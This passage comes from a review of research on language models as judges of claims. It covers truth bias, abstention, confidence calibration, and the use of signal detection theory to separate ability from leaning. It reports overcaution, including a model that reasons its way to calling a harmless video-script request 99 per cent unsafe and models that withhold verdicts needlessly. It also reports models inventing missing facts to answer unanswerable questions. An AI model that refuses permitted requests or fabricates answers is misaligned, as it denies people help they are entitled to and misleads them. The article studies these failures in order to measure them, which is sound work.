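| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet (reasoning) | 44.8% | 64.0% |
| DeepSeek | V3 | 55.3% | 52.3% |
| DeepSeek | R1 (reasoning) | 78.7% | 56.7% |

On average, the reasoning models judged 59 per cent of the reviews truthful and the others 71 per cent. Barkett and colleagues conclude that reasoning models are less truth-biased than other models but more so than people. The results differed between models, however. DeepSeek's reasoning model was much more likely than its counterpart to judge a review truthful, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet leaned slightly towards judging reviews deceptive. All three reasoning models were more accurate than their counterparts, whether they judged more or fewer reviews truthful.

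The wording of the prompt mattered more than the average difference between the two kinds of model. Asked neutrally whether the writer was lying, Claude 3.7 Sonnet judged 66.5 per cent of the reviews truthful. When the prompt said that the text "might be deceptive or truthful", the figure fell to 29 per cent, and the model judged about six in ten of the honest reviews deceptive. The models in each pair also differ in more than reasoning, and Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that they found a correlation rather than a cause. Sathyanathan and colleagues isolated the effect of reasoning better by changing the reasoning setting within each model.

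Reasoning may also make a judge too suspicious. Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, asked models to label fact-checked claims from social media as real or fake. Reasoning models caught more of the fake claims than ordinary models, but the researchers attribute this to a general readiness to answer "fake". Reasoning models ran more checks, and a single failed check tended to decide the verdict, a pattern the researchers call *over-verification*. Adding parts to a claim has the same effect when a strict checker requires every part to pass.

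This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Wang and colleagues counted the checks and gave an example, but did not test whether the same model calls fewer claims fake when it runs fewer checks. The models they compared also came from different developers. Another experiment suggests that many of the checks were useless. The researchers deleted steps one at a time from explanations that had reached the correct verdict, and for 43 per cent of the steps, a small model became more confident in that verdict after the deletion.

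### Giving up "I don't know"

Wang and colleagues' models had to choose between the labels "real" and "fake", so they could not withhold a verdict. When models can withhold one, reasoning tends to make them do so less often. *AbstentionBench* tested this on 20 sets of questions, many of which have no definite answer. For example, one question asks how much of a drug to give a dog at 5 mg per kilogram but omits the dog's weight. Although these are questions rather than claims, a model that names a dose has in effect accepted that the information given is enough to determine it.

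The researchers compared each of two reasoning models with the model it was trained from, so each pair shared an architecture and most of its training. On average, the reasoning models declined to answer unanswerable questions 24 per cent less often. The drop extended to mathematics and science, the subjects on which developers concentrate reasoning training. In one example, the model invented the missing facts and used them to solve the problem.

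Allowing more reasoning did not help models withhold answers correctly. When the researchers raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens (the short pieces of text that models read and write), it solved more of the answerable problems, but its rate of correct withholding stayed level or fell. The trend was the same for a second model, while results for OpenAI's o1 were mixed. The reasoning traces often included expressions of uncertainty that were missing from the final answers, as in the traces about false presuppositions.

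Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models*, repeated the comparison with six model families. The reasoning versions were worse at withholding answers than at giving them, while the ordinary versions were better at withholding. The reasoning models often identified the missing information within at most about the first quarter of the trace but continued reasoning, and their traces for unanswerable questions were at least as long as those for answerable ones.

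People in the same study recognised unanswerable questions more reliably than any of the reasoning models and spent about as long on them as on answerable ones. But their task was easier, because they first saw examples of both kinds of question and then chose between "Answerable" and "Not definitively answerable". The models had to point out the problem in their own words, although the prompt warned them that information might be missing.

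### More certain, right or wrong

A model's confidence in a verdict can be useful even when it states the verdict without hedging. If its confidence is lower for wrong verdicts than for correct ones, a user can discard the low-confidence verdicts. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2026) tested whether reasoning preserves this difference. In one of their tasks, a model reads a document and an answer, then decides whether the document supports the answer. They calculated its confidence from the probabilities it assigned to the two possible verdicts.

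Lynx-8B, a model trained for this task, was right 83.0 per cent of the time with reasoning and 71.9 per cent without it. But when it was limited to rejecting at most 1 per cent of the supported answers, it caught fewer of the unsupported answers with reasoning (35.4 per cent) than without it (46.5 per cent).

This can happen because accuracy depends only on which side of 50 per cent the model's confidence falls, while results under the strict limit depend on how confidence ranks the answers. With reasoning, Lynx-8B wrongly rejected about 170 in every 1,000 supported answers at its usual threshold. To get down to 10, the user has to require more confidence before accepting a rejection. If the model is almost certain about most of the 170, the threshold has to rise so far that it also removes many correct rejections.

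Chegini and colleagues tracked how this certainty grew in a related task, judging whether a request is safe. When asked for a script for a 60-second video about making money with AI tools, the model gave a 9 per cent probability that the request was unsafe before it began reasoning. It then wrote that the topic might attract people who are vulnerable to scams, and by the end of the trace the probability had reached 99 per cent. The same rise appeared on average across safe requests that the model ended up calling unsafe. That average leaves out the requests for which reasoning corrected a wrong first impression.

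Jurayj, Cheng and Van Durme (2025) report a more favourable result in *Is That Your Final Answer?*. They let models answer only when their confidence exceeded a set level, and found that more reasoning produced more correct answers and greater confidence in them. This is compatible with Chegini and colleagues' findings, since confidence can rise for both right and wrong verdicts. Whether a user can then use confidence to tell them apart depends on which rises more. The two studies also used different tasks, and a model can often check its working when solving a problem in a way it cannot when judging whether a request is safe.

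### Can one account fit these results?

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences between the tasks.

| Task | What the task leads the model to look for | When withholding counts as right | Main change with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with presuppositions | Often, support for the user's claim | Only on mixed claims | More accurate, usually fewer neutral answers |
| Hotel reviews | Signs of lying | Never | More accurate, but credulity rises or falls |
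| Social media claims | Signs of fakery | Never | More claims called fake |
| Unanswerable questions | A solution | On every unanswerable question | Less withholding |
| Answers checked against a document | Unsupported statements | Never | More accurate, more extreme confidence |

One explanation fits most of the results in the table. As a model reasons, it gathers considerations that bear on the question as asked, and it reaches a more definite verdict than it would have without reasoning. The wording of the task influences which considerations it gathers, so it finds support when asked to confirm a claim and faults when told to look for fakes. Similarly, Sathyanathan and colleagues say that reasoning training rewards a single, correct final answer and so encourages models to settle on one.

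Whether giving more definite verdicts improves a model's score depends on how often a definite verdict is right. At most 15 per cent of Sathyanathan and colleagues' claims were mixed, so a model that stopped giving neutral answers was likely to gain overall. *AbstentionBench*'s main measure counts only questions that a model should decline, so the same change can only lower the score. Both effects appeared in a single study, where GPT-OSS 20B's accuracy rose by 11 points overall but fell by 18 points on mixed claims. However, a combined score that also penalises needless withholding fell in *AbstentionBench* too, so the choice of measure does not fully explain that result.

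Some findings do not fit this account. The two Qwen models gave slightly more neutral answers to mixed claims when they reasoned. The account also does not explain why DeepSeek's reasoning model became more likely to accept claims and OpenAI's less likely on the same prompts. The models that Ling and colleagues tested on logic problems wrote out their reasoning but still withheld a verdict a third of the time. None of these studies varied the wording, the answer format and the mix of claims together, so the account remains an interpretation of separate experiments.

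Reasoning can also introduce either failure by itself. Zhao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Thinking in a Crowd*, gave two models 6,828 school science questions, with reasoning on and off. They then examined questions that a model got right without reasoning and wrong with it, and sorted the causes into five types:

- concentrating on a minor aspect of the question
- stretching a correct rule beyond its scope
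- reasoning correctly but giving the wrong final answer
- relying on false facts
- failing to choose between several interpretations

Applying a rule too broadly is over-generalised reasoning. Failing to choose resembles over-caution, although these models had to pick an answer and so guessed. Such cases were uncommon. For Qwen3-8B, reasoning spoiled a correct answer on about 1 per cent of the questions and corrected a wrong one on 11 per cent. For Hunyuan-7B, the figures were 7.5 and 20 per cent.

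### Reasoning from bad evidence

Zhao and colleagues also placed short background notes before the questions. In one question, the model must identify the figure of speech in the remark that nobody goes to a certain restaurant anymore because it is too crowded. The correct answer is a paradox. A helpful note defines a paradox correctly, and a misleading one defines it as an exaggeration for effect. The table shows accuracy first without reasoning and then with it.

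| Notes supplied | Qwen3-8B | Hunyuan-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.4% → 96.2% | 70.1% → 83.1% |
| One helpful | 90.3% → 97.1% | 81.6% → 89.3% |
| One helpful, one misleading | 85.8% → 93.0% | 74.4% → 83.3% |
| Two misleading | 74.9% → 77.0% | 63.6% → 62.5% |

In Zhao and colleagues' tests, reasoning rarely made the final answer worse, though it lost most of its advantage when all the evidence was bad. Qwen3-8B was more accurate with reasoning in every row, and Hunyuan-7B in every row but the last, where the difference was one point. Zhao and colleagues conclude that reasoning amplifies the damage done by misleading notes, and both models did lose more accuracy to two misleading notes when they reasoned, about 19 points for Qwen3-8B compared with 11 without reasoning. But they also started from a higher accuracy when they reasoned, so they had more to lose.

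Some of these errors may also not be the model's fault. The notes appeared as background for the question, and a judge who has to decide from supplied documents would be right to use the definition given. The opposite happened in Metales and Grabenheinrich's experiment, where phi4 rejected well-sourced updates because they contradicted what it had learned. A model that always followed its documents would do well there but badly here. More reasoning cannot settle which source to trust unless the text or the model's existing knowledge gives it a reason to prefer one.

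### Experiments without results

Accurate, relevant evidence can still leave a claim undecided. Mohammadi and colleagues tested this by giving models descriptions of a paper's experiments, its outcomes, both or neither. In further runs, they gave the models a random half of the relevant items.

In the water example, a description of the experiment would include the dose and duration but not whether blood pressure fell. If a model cannot predict the result from the design, the description should barely change its verdict.

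That did not happen on claims from Matter-of-Fact, the materials science dataset of both feasible and infeasible claims. Each figure below is average accuracy over five runs.

| Model | Claim alone | Half the experiments | All the experiments | Half the outcomes | All the outcomes | All of both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 68% | 67% | 70% | 67% | 66% | 66% |
| GPT-4o | 60% | 52% | 55% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
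| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 67% | 48% | 53% | 69% | 66% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 64% | 53% | 57% | 67% | 66% | 65% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 65% | 55% | 57% | 68% | 66% | 66% |

Four of the five models did worse with experiment descriptions than with no evidence, while GPT-5.1 barely changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 67 per cent to 53 per cent with all the descriptions and to 48 per cent with half of them. Mohammadi and colleagues suggest that these four models responded to descriptions that matched the claim in topic and wording, even where the dose or the measured quantity differed, and then committed to an answer based on whatever partial evidence they had.

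The paper also emphasises that accuracy did not rise or fall steadily with the amount of evidence. This is less certain, because the gaps between half and all of the experiments were 2 to 5 points, and results typically varied by 3 to 5 points between runs. However, the 14-point drop for Gemini 2.5 Pro is too large to dismiss as variation between runs.

The experiment descriptions may have made GPT-4o more willing to accept claims without helping it understand the science. Mohammadi and colleagues also tested the models on REASONS, a dataset in which every claim has support in the literature it cites, so accuracy is just the share of claims a model accepts. When GPT-4o received the descriptions, its accuracy rose from 79 to 98 per cent on REASONS but fell from 60 to 55 per cent on the mixed claims. Better understanding should have raised both figures, whereas greater willingness to accept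 claims would raise accuracy where every claim is supported and could lower it where many are not.

As a rough estimate of the effect, suppose that 50 of every 100 mixed claims are feasible and that GPT-4o accepted all 50 in both conditions. An accuracy of 60 per cent would then mean that it rejected 10 of the 50 infeasible claims, and an accuracy of 55 per cent would mean that it rejected 5. False acceptances would have risen from 80 to 90 per cent of the infeasible claims. The other scores that Mohammadi and colleagues report are broadly consistent with this pattern.

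This is an inference, because the published accuracies do not separate errors on feasible claims from errors on infeasible ones. The two datasets also differ in subject and construction, so the descriptions may have been more informative for REASONS. But both Gemini models and Grok changed in the same directions as GPT-4o, becoming less accurate on the mixed claims and accepting more claims in REASONS. This may be because a detailed experiment suggests that researchers had good reason to test the claim, which is also true of many infeasible claims.

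Outcomes did less harm, and Mohammadi and colleagues conclude that they are the more reliable kind of evidence. But they helped less than one might expect, given that a paper's results should decide most claims drawn from it. With all the extracted outcomes, all five models were right only 64 to 66 per cent of the time. Such similar scores suggest a shared limit. The extraction kept at most five outcomes per paper and may have missed the one that mattered, or some labels may be debatable.

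The outcomes did not help by a second measure, the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 when verdicts are unrelated to the labels and 1 when they match perfectly. Every model scored lower with all the outcomes than with the claim alone, although the difference for GPT-4o was only 0.02. The outcomes seem to have made some models' verdicts less one-sided without making the models better at telling feasible claims from infeasible ones.

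The design of the experiment also encouraged the overcommitment that Mohammadi and colleagues describe. Models had only two labels to choose from, and the researchers told them to pick the best-supported one if the evidence was insufficient or conflicting, and to mention their uncertainty in the explanation. A model that followed this instruction could still appear to have overcommitted, because the researchers scored explanations only by how many words they shared with a reference text. The printed prompt also included an instruction to base the decision on the evidence provided. If the same rule applied when models saw only experiments, it may have discouraged them from using the knowledge that had produced better results when they had no evidence.

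Developers have since replaced all five models. GPT-5.1 already showed no drop on the mixed claims, so the effect of experiment descriptions may have weakened or disappeared in current models.

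## How can a test tell a poor judge from a biased one?

In Mohammadi and colleagues' study, experiment descriptions lowered GPT-4o's accuracy, but accuracy alone could not show whether the model had become a poorer judge or only a more lenient one. A poor judge cannot tell true claims from false ones and needs better knowledge or evidence. A biased judge can tell them apart but accepts claims too readily or too reluctantly, so it could improve just by moving its decision threshold.

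Accuracy does not distinguish poor judgement from bias, because a judge can make more errors of one kind and fewer of the other without changing the total. Suppose a test has 100 true and 100 false claims. One judge accepts 90 of the true claims and 50 of the false ones, and another accepts 50 of the true claims and 10 of the false ones. Both judges are right about 140 of the 200 claims.

Real models show the same pattern. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on deciding when to call an external tool. Their accuracies were 65 and 64 per cent, but gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi-3.5-mini called it in most cases, including many where it should not have. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested 60 ways of setting up a model to grade answers, all of them at least 92.7 per cent accurate.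 On items classed as near agreements, Gemini 3.7 Flash was lenient every time and GPT-5.5 never was.

### Separating ability from leaning

*Signal detection theory* replaces the single accuracy figure with two numbers. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the mid-twentieth century, partly to study how well radar operators distinguish real echoes from noise. Applied to claims, it models a judge as giving each claim a score for how strong the case for it seems. The scores of true claims form a bell curve, and the scores of false claims form an overlapping curve of the same width, centred lower on the scale. The judge accepts every claim that scores above its decision threshold.

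The calculation uses *H*, the share of true claims that the judge accepts in the test, and *F*, the share of false claims that it accepts. The function *z*, the inverse of the normal distribution function, converts each share into a distance in standard deviations. For example, *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. A judge that accepts 84 per cent of true claims therefore has its threshold about one standard deviation below the centre of the curve for true claims.

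d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Both *z*(*H*) and *z*(*F*) are distances from the threshold to the centre of a curve. Subtracting *z*(*F*) from *z*(*H*) cancels the threshold and leaves the distance between the two centres, which is the judge's *discriminating ability*, d′. A judge with a d′ of 0 accepts true and false claims equally often. With the threshold halfway between the curves, a d′ of 1 gives an accuracy of 69 per cent, and a d′ of 2 gives 84 per cent.

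The other number, c, is the threshold's position relative to that halfway point. A negative c means the judge leans towards accepting claims, and a positive c means the judge leans towards rejecting them. The two imaginary judges both have a d′ of 1.28, but c is −0.64 for the lenient one and +0.64 for the strict one.

The sign of c depends on which response the researchers count. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026) applies the same formulas to refusals of unsafe requests, so a negative c in that study means the model leans towards refusing.

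### Working through Matter-of-Fact

Calculating d′ and c requires separate results for true and false claims. Matter-of-Fact, the materials science dataset by Jansen and colleagues, provides them. It contains about 8,400 claims from 500 papers on superconductors, semiconductors, batteries and aerospace materials. A language model read each paper and wrote claims in pairs, one true and one false or clearly infeasible. The researchers told it to avoid wording that would give away the answer, and not to write false claims that merely lacked evidence. They kept equal numbers of true and false claims, so guessing scores 50 per cent.

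Jansen and colleagues allowed models to use only what was known before the source paper appeared, so they excluded later papers from the models' literature searches. They could not remove what a model had learned in training, but accuracy differed by only about one percentage point between papers from before and after each model's training cut-off. A materials scientist also checked 100 claims against their source papers and agreed with the labels in 93 per cent of cases at first, and in 99 per cent after seeing the language model's explanations. The lower figure is the more independent check, although most of the initial disagreements arose because the expert had missed evidence.

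When prompted to reason step by step, GPT-4o-mini accepted 89 per cent of the true claims and 60 per cent of the infeasible ones. Since *z*(0.89) is 1.227 and *z*(0.60) is 0.253, d′ is 0.97 and c is −0.74. With twenty solved examples added to the prompt, the model accepted 58 per cent of the true claims and 25 per cent of the infeasible ones, which gives a d′ of 0.88 and a c of +0.24. The examples hardly changed how well the model told true claims from infeasible ones, but they shifted its bias from accepting claims to rejecting them.

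| Model and method | H | F | Accuracy | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, step by step | 0.89 | 0.60 | 65% | 0.97 | −0.74 |
| GPT-4o-mini, with examples | 0.58 | 0.25 | 66% | 0.88 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with examples | 0.87 | 0.44 | 72% | 1.28 | −0.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7, with examples and retrieval | 0.64 | 0.23 | 71% | 1.10 | +0.19 |
| o4-mini, step by step | 0.62 | 0.46 | 58% | 0.41 | −0.10 |
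| o4-mini, with examples | 0.71 | 0.30 | 71% | 1.08 | −0.01 |

These models are old, so the figures illustrate the method rather than what current models can do. Claude Sonnet 3.7's leaning also reversed, with almost no change in accuracy, when it received passages from earlier papers. With the examples, by contrast, o4-mini's d′ more than doubled while its c stayed close to zero, so it became a better judge without becoming stricter or more lenient.

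The two numbers also show how much of a model's error comes from bias. With the first prompt, GPT-4o-mini had a d′ of 0.97 and was right 65 per cent of the time. An unbiased judge with the same d′ would be right about 69 per cent of the time, so moving the threshold to remove the bias would have corrected only about 4 of the model's 35 errors per hundred claims. Most of its errors came from difficulty telling true claims from false ones.

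It is harder to say why the leaning changed. Half of the twenty examples were false, which may have taught GPT-4o-mini to expect more false claims. But the same examples made Claude Sonnet 3.7 more willing to accept claims, moving its c from −0.26 to −0.49. Retrieval also had inconsistent effects, making Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o4-mini stricter but GPT-4o-mini more lenient.

The same calculation works for the two newer models that Do Rosario and Atef tested on claims with supporting documents. GPT-6 Astra has a d′ of 1.70 and a c of +0.22, and Jev has a d′ of 1.64 and a c of −0.09, so they are about equally good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. Jev was slightly more accurate, probably because 60 per cent of the claims were supported, which favoured the model more willing to accept claims.

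### When the judge can answer "unknown"

A judge that can withhold a verdict needs two thresholds. It accepts claims that score above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one, and answers "unknown" to those in between. The table shows what happens to a judge with a d′ of 2 as the gap between the thresholds widens evenly around the halfway point. The evidence settles every claim, and half the claims are true and half false.

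| Width of the gap | Right verdicts | Wrong verdicts | Withheld | Confidence needed for a verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gap | 84% | 16% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 standard deviation | 69% | 7% | 24% | 73% |
| 2 standard deviations | 50% | 2% | 48% | 88% |

Opening a gap of one standard deviation prevents 1.6 right verdicts for each wrong one. Widening it from one standard deviation to two prevents more than 4 right verdicts for each wrong one. Whether a gap is too wide therefore depends on how much worse a wrong verdict is than no verdict. If the gap is wider than this trade-off justifies, the judge often withholds verdicts needlessly, which is one of the six errors in the table of outcomes. If the gap is too narrow, the judge accepts or rejects claims that the evidence doesn't settle. The scores of these claims tend to fall between the two curves.

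A tester can find both thresholds from the results. For the upper threshold, the tester calculates c from the shares of true and false claims that the judge accepts. For the lower one, the tester counts "unknown" as an acceptance and calculates c again. The difference between the two values is the width of the gap.

The share of withheld verdicts is a poor substitute for this calculation. Suppose two judges give a verdict only when they are at least 75 per cent sure. If their scores follow the bell curves, a judge with a d′ of 2 withholds 27 per cent of its verdicts, while one with a d′ of 1 withholds 67 per cent. The weaker judge withholds more because its scores are less informative, even though both apply the same standard.

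*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) tested whether open models abstain more often when told to require more certainty. In its scoring rule, a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0, and an abstention a stated amount *t*, so a model should answer only when its chance of being right exceeds *t*. Raising *t* from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the average rate by 0.8 percentage points. The reply format had a much larger effect. When *t* was 0.75, adding a line that limited the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate from 20 to 91 per cent.

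### A model that almost always answers "False"

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) used signal detection theory to compare models' answers with their internal representations. One test used 748 pairs of true and false negated statements, such as the true statement "The city of Bokaro is not in China." It covered six small open models before and after their developers trained them to act as assistants.

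Before that training, two of the models, OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, answered "False" almost every time, with c at 2.6 and 3.0. Since half the statements were false, their accuracy would have been close to 50 per cent, the same as guessing. But a simple classifier that Laubrock trained on the models' hidden states separated true statements from false ones perfectly, so the networks contained the information and the answers made little use of it.

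Answers that hardly vary provide little information about d′. Laubrock therefore calculated it from scores for how strongly each model favoured "True" over "False" on each statement, including when it answered "False". OLMo 2 had a d′ of 0.80 and Apertus had −0.88. A negative d′ means the model generally favoured "True" more strongly for false statements than for true ones. Moving the threshold cannot cause or correct this, because it leaves the order of the scores unchanged.

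The likely cause is the word "not". A classifier trained on simple statements, such as one placing Bokaro in India, ranked the negated statements in the wrong order. It had apparently learned to detect whether a city and a country belong together, and ignored the negation. The models' answers may have followed the same pattern, although Laubrock did not test this statement by statement. After training on example conversations, OLMo 2's d′ rose to 3.36 and Apertus's to 4.54, the highest value the test could measure.

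Signal detection theory can also show when a warning makes a model more sceptical without making it a better judge. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked three models to rate the credibility of genuine information and of passages written by language models. They measured discrimination with the AUC, the chance that a genuine item gets a higher rating than a generated one (0.5 is guessing). Most of the warnings and other messages they added had a larger effect on the bias measure c than on the AUC. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, even an unrelated message shifted c by about 0.3 but changed the AUC by less than 0.005.

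Some warnings improved discrimination. A plain warning raised Gemma-2-27B's AUC by 0.061. But when annotators checked 150 of the generated passages, they found 114 true and none verifiably false. Gemma had become better at telling the two sources apart, but not necessarily at telling true claims from false ones.

### When d′ and c mislead

The formulas assume that the two bell curves are equally wide. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested this with three small models answering factual questions and found that the assumption failed in all 42 conditions. The scores were the probabilities the models gave their own answers, and these varied more for right answers than for wrong ones. In one typical set of conditions, the spread for wrong answers was roughly 0.6 to 0.8 times the spread for right ones.

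If the two curves have different widths, a change of threshold can look like a change in ability. Suppose the curve for false claims is 0.6 times as wide as the one for true claims, and a judge accepts 82 per cent of true claims and 50 per cent of false ones. The formula gives a d′ of 0.9. If the judge only raises its threshold, so that it accepts 62 per cent of true claims and 16 per cent of false ones, d′ rises to 1.3. If GPT-4o-mini's curves differ in this way, the twenty examples harmed its judgement more than the small drop in d′ suggests. One pair of acceptance rates is not enough to estimate the widths. Cacioli estimated them by treating each level of confidence as a separate threshold, which gives many pairs.

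Rates of 0 or 1 cause a different problem, because they make *z* infinite. Researchers usually add 0.5 to each count and 1 to each total. Claude Opus 5.5's perfect record on the 38 valid and 38 impossible designs of Yang and Wang then gives a d′ of 4.5. The same record on 380 designs of each kind would give 6.0, so the corrected d′ depends partly on the size of the test.

Small samples are especially unreliable when a judge gives nearly the same answer every time. When Yang and Wang asked for full answers, Claude Opus 5 accepted all 20 valid beams and 19 of the 20 impossible ones. Its corrected d′ is 0.52 and its c is −1.72. Rejecting one more impossible beam would have raised d′ to 0.80. Matter-of-Fact avoids most of this uncertainty because it has about 2,200 claims of each kind. Chance could still explain GPT-4o-mini's fall in d′ from 0.97 to 0.88, but not the reversal in c.

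Both d′ and c depend on the examples in the test as well as on the model. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) asked a model to check answers to the same 1,929 questions with different kinds of wrong answers. The model accepted 31 per cent of the plausible wrong answers but only 11 per cent of the clearly wrong ones, and d′ rose from 2.57 to 3.07. These figures imply that c moved from about −0.8 to −0.3, although the model may have kept the same threshold. Easier false claims score lower, which moves the halfway point down and makes an unchanged threshold look stricter, so Dong and colleagues warn against comparing c between tests with different mixes of examples.

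A positive c can also reflect a preference for a particular word. Dong and colleagues asked 16 models whether using a tool was wise, and then whether it was a mistake. For four of the models, the apparent reluctance to act came mostly from a preference for answering "No". The other 12 were still reluctant after the researchers corrected for this preference.

Leaning towards "true" or "false" can be rational. If both kinds of error are equally bad, the best value of c is the natural logarithm of the ratio of false to true claims, divided by d′. Matter-of-Fact has equal numbers of each, so its best c is 0. GPT-4o-mini's c of −0.74 would have been best if about 67 per cent of the claims had been true. That may be a sensible expectation for a model trained on scientific papers, which tend to report positive claims, as Jansen and colleagues note.

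The relative harm of each kind of error matters as much as the proportions of true and false claims. Jansen and colleagues consider a system that generates hypotheses of which only 1 per cent are true. With retrieval, o4-mini accepted 60 per cent of true claims and 18 per cent of infeasible ones. If it screened 10,000 of these hypotheses at those rates, it would send about 1,840 for testing, including 60 of the 100 true ones. If a missed discovery were only as bad as a wasted experiment, the formula would set c at about +3.9, and the model would accept almost nothing. If a missed discovery were 99 times as bad, the best c would be 0 again.

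Models adjust to stated proportions, but often by the wrong amount. In a separate task, Laubrock asked models whether texts were written by people or by AI, and told them that either 20 or 80 per cent were by AI. On average, changing the stated proportion moved c by 1.19 and d′ by only 0.14, which supports treating the two as largely separate. Before assistant training, the models adjusted their preferences by 6 to 51 per cent of the ideal amount. After training, five of the six adjusted by 1.3 to 3.9 times the ideal amount.

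## How can a test tell over-caution from correct hedging?

A judge with a wide gap between its two thresholds withholds many verdicts, but the width of the gap does not show whether it withholds too many. *Bridging the computational-experimental gap*, a study of possible treatments for Alzheimer's disease, illustrates the difficulty. The researchers compared a language model's classifications of 50 abstracts with those of human experts. The model and the experts disagreed on nine, and each time the model answered "neutral" and the experts "positive". The researchers treat this as a safe kind of error, but they also describe the evidence in these abstracts as weak or indirect, so "neutral" may have been the better answer. To find out, we need to know what each abstract establishes and what the model could have worked out from it.

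### Two reasons to hedge

Sometimes nobody has enough evidence to settle a claim, as with the claim about one extra glass of water. At other times people know the answer but the model never learned it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, use birthdays as an example. An obituary may be the only text that mentions a person's birthday, and a model is unlikely to retain a fact it has seen only once. They prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20 per cent of birthdays appear exactly once in the training text, a model that has only learned to predict text will get at least about 20 per cent of birthdays wrong. Later training can teach the model to withhold those answers.

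If the evidence does not settle a claim, every model should answer "unknown". If the evidence does settle it but a model lacks the relevant fact, "unknown" is still right for that model, though a better-informed one should answer "true" or "false". An ordinary answer key cannot record this difference because it gives each claim the same correct answer for every model.

*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) therefore defines truth relative to what a model has learned. A statement is *true* for a model if the model's knowledge gives it a probability above a chosen threshold. It is *false* if its denial passes a threshold, and *neither* if both fall short. The two probabilities need not add up to 1, so both can be low. "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate" is *neither* for any model, because the researchers invented both names. "The city of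 Bissau is in Congo" is factually false, but it is *neither* for a model that never came across Bissau in training.

Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad trained classifiers on the hidden states of 16 open models and found a signal for *neither* that differed from the signals for *true* and *false*. A tester might use this signal to check whether a model had grounds for a verdict it withheld. But their published examples of *neither* all contain invented words, so the signal may partly reflect unfamiliar spelling. Real facts that a model has not learned would make a better test, but the researchers point out that we generally do not know which facts those are.

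In their published rules, developers ask models to express doubt in proportion to the evidence. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, counts being calibrated as part of honesty. It also describes excessive caution as a risk just as real as harm or dishonesty, although that passage is about helpfulness in general. OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec, and according to Kalai and colleagues, most of whom worked at OpenAI, the December 2025 version ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) report an August update that clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises and added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits".

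A test needs a measure of how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, which a ranking does not provide. Suppose a model is 60 per cent sure of a verdict. It should give the verdict if an error does as much harm as a correct verdict does good, but withhold it if an error does twice that much harm.

### Taking away the evidence that decides the claim

A tester can separate over-caution from correct hedging by presenting the same claim with and without the evidence that decides it. For example, to test the claim that systolic blood pressure fell in Nakamura and colleagues' trial, the tester writes three versions of the trial report. The model should accept the claim when the report gives the real figures, a fall from 123.8 to 117.4 mmHg, reject it when the figures are swapped, and withhold judgement when they are left out. A model that answers "unknown" because the topic is medical or the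 vocabulary is difficult will do so for all three versions, while a model that responds to the evidence will do so only when the figures are missing.

Suppose two models judge 100 supported, 100 refuted and 100 undecidable claims.

| Verdicts withheld | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| On 100 undecidable claims | 90 | 90 |
| On 100 supported claims | 40 | 10 |
| On 100 refuted claims | 40 | 10 |
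| In total | 170 | 110 |
| Share of withheld verdicts that were right to withhold | 53% | 82% |

The two models would score the same on a test with only undecidable claims. The last row, the *precision* of withholding, shows the difference. But precision also depends on the mix of claims. With only 10 undecidable claims, model B would withhold 9 verdicts correctly and 20 needlessly, and its precision would fall to 31 per cent although its behaviour had not changed. It is therefore safer to report the rates of needless withholding, 40 and 10 per cent, next to the share of undecidable claims each model recognised.

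A tester can learn more from pairs of items than from these totals, because each pair shows how a model responded to the same claim under both conditions.

| With the decisive evidence | Without it | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Decides correctly | Withholds | Correct hedging |
| Withholds | Withholds | Over-caution, or failure to understand the evidence |
| Decides | Decides | Guessing, or knowledge from memory |
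| Withholds | Decides | The evidence confused the model |

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, built pairs like these from 142 factual questions by removing the person or thing that each question was about. A question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The best response to the shortened version is to ask who is meant. Five open models answered both versions of every question, giving 710 replies per version.

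| Question | Answered correctly | Answered wrongly | Asked for clarification or declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 59.9% | 38.5% | 1.7% |
| Shortened | 31.8% | 34.5% | 33.7% |

The models rarely withheld an answer needlessly. They declined only 12 times when the question was complete, and nine of those questions referred to answer options that the prompt did not show. Their usual failure was to answer both the complete question and the version with the name removed. In those cases, removing the name turned 97 correct answers into wrong ones and 20 wrong answers into correct ones.

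The correct answers to shortened questions reveal a weakness in the design. Some were lucky, but Sadi and colleagues acknowledge that some shortened questions still pointed strongly to one answer. Answering those questions was not a mistake. A tester who removes evidence has to check that the remaining text doesn't still point strongly to one answer, even for someone with ordinary background knowledge.

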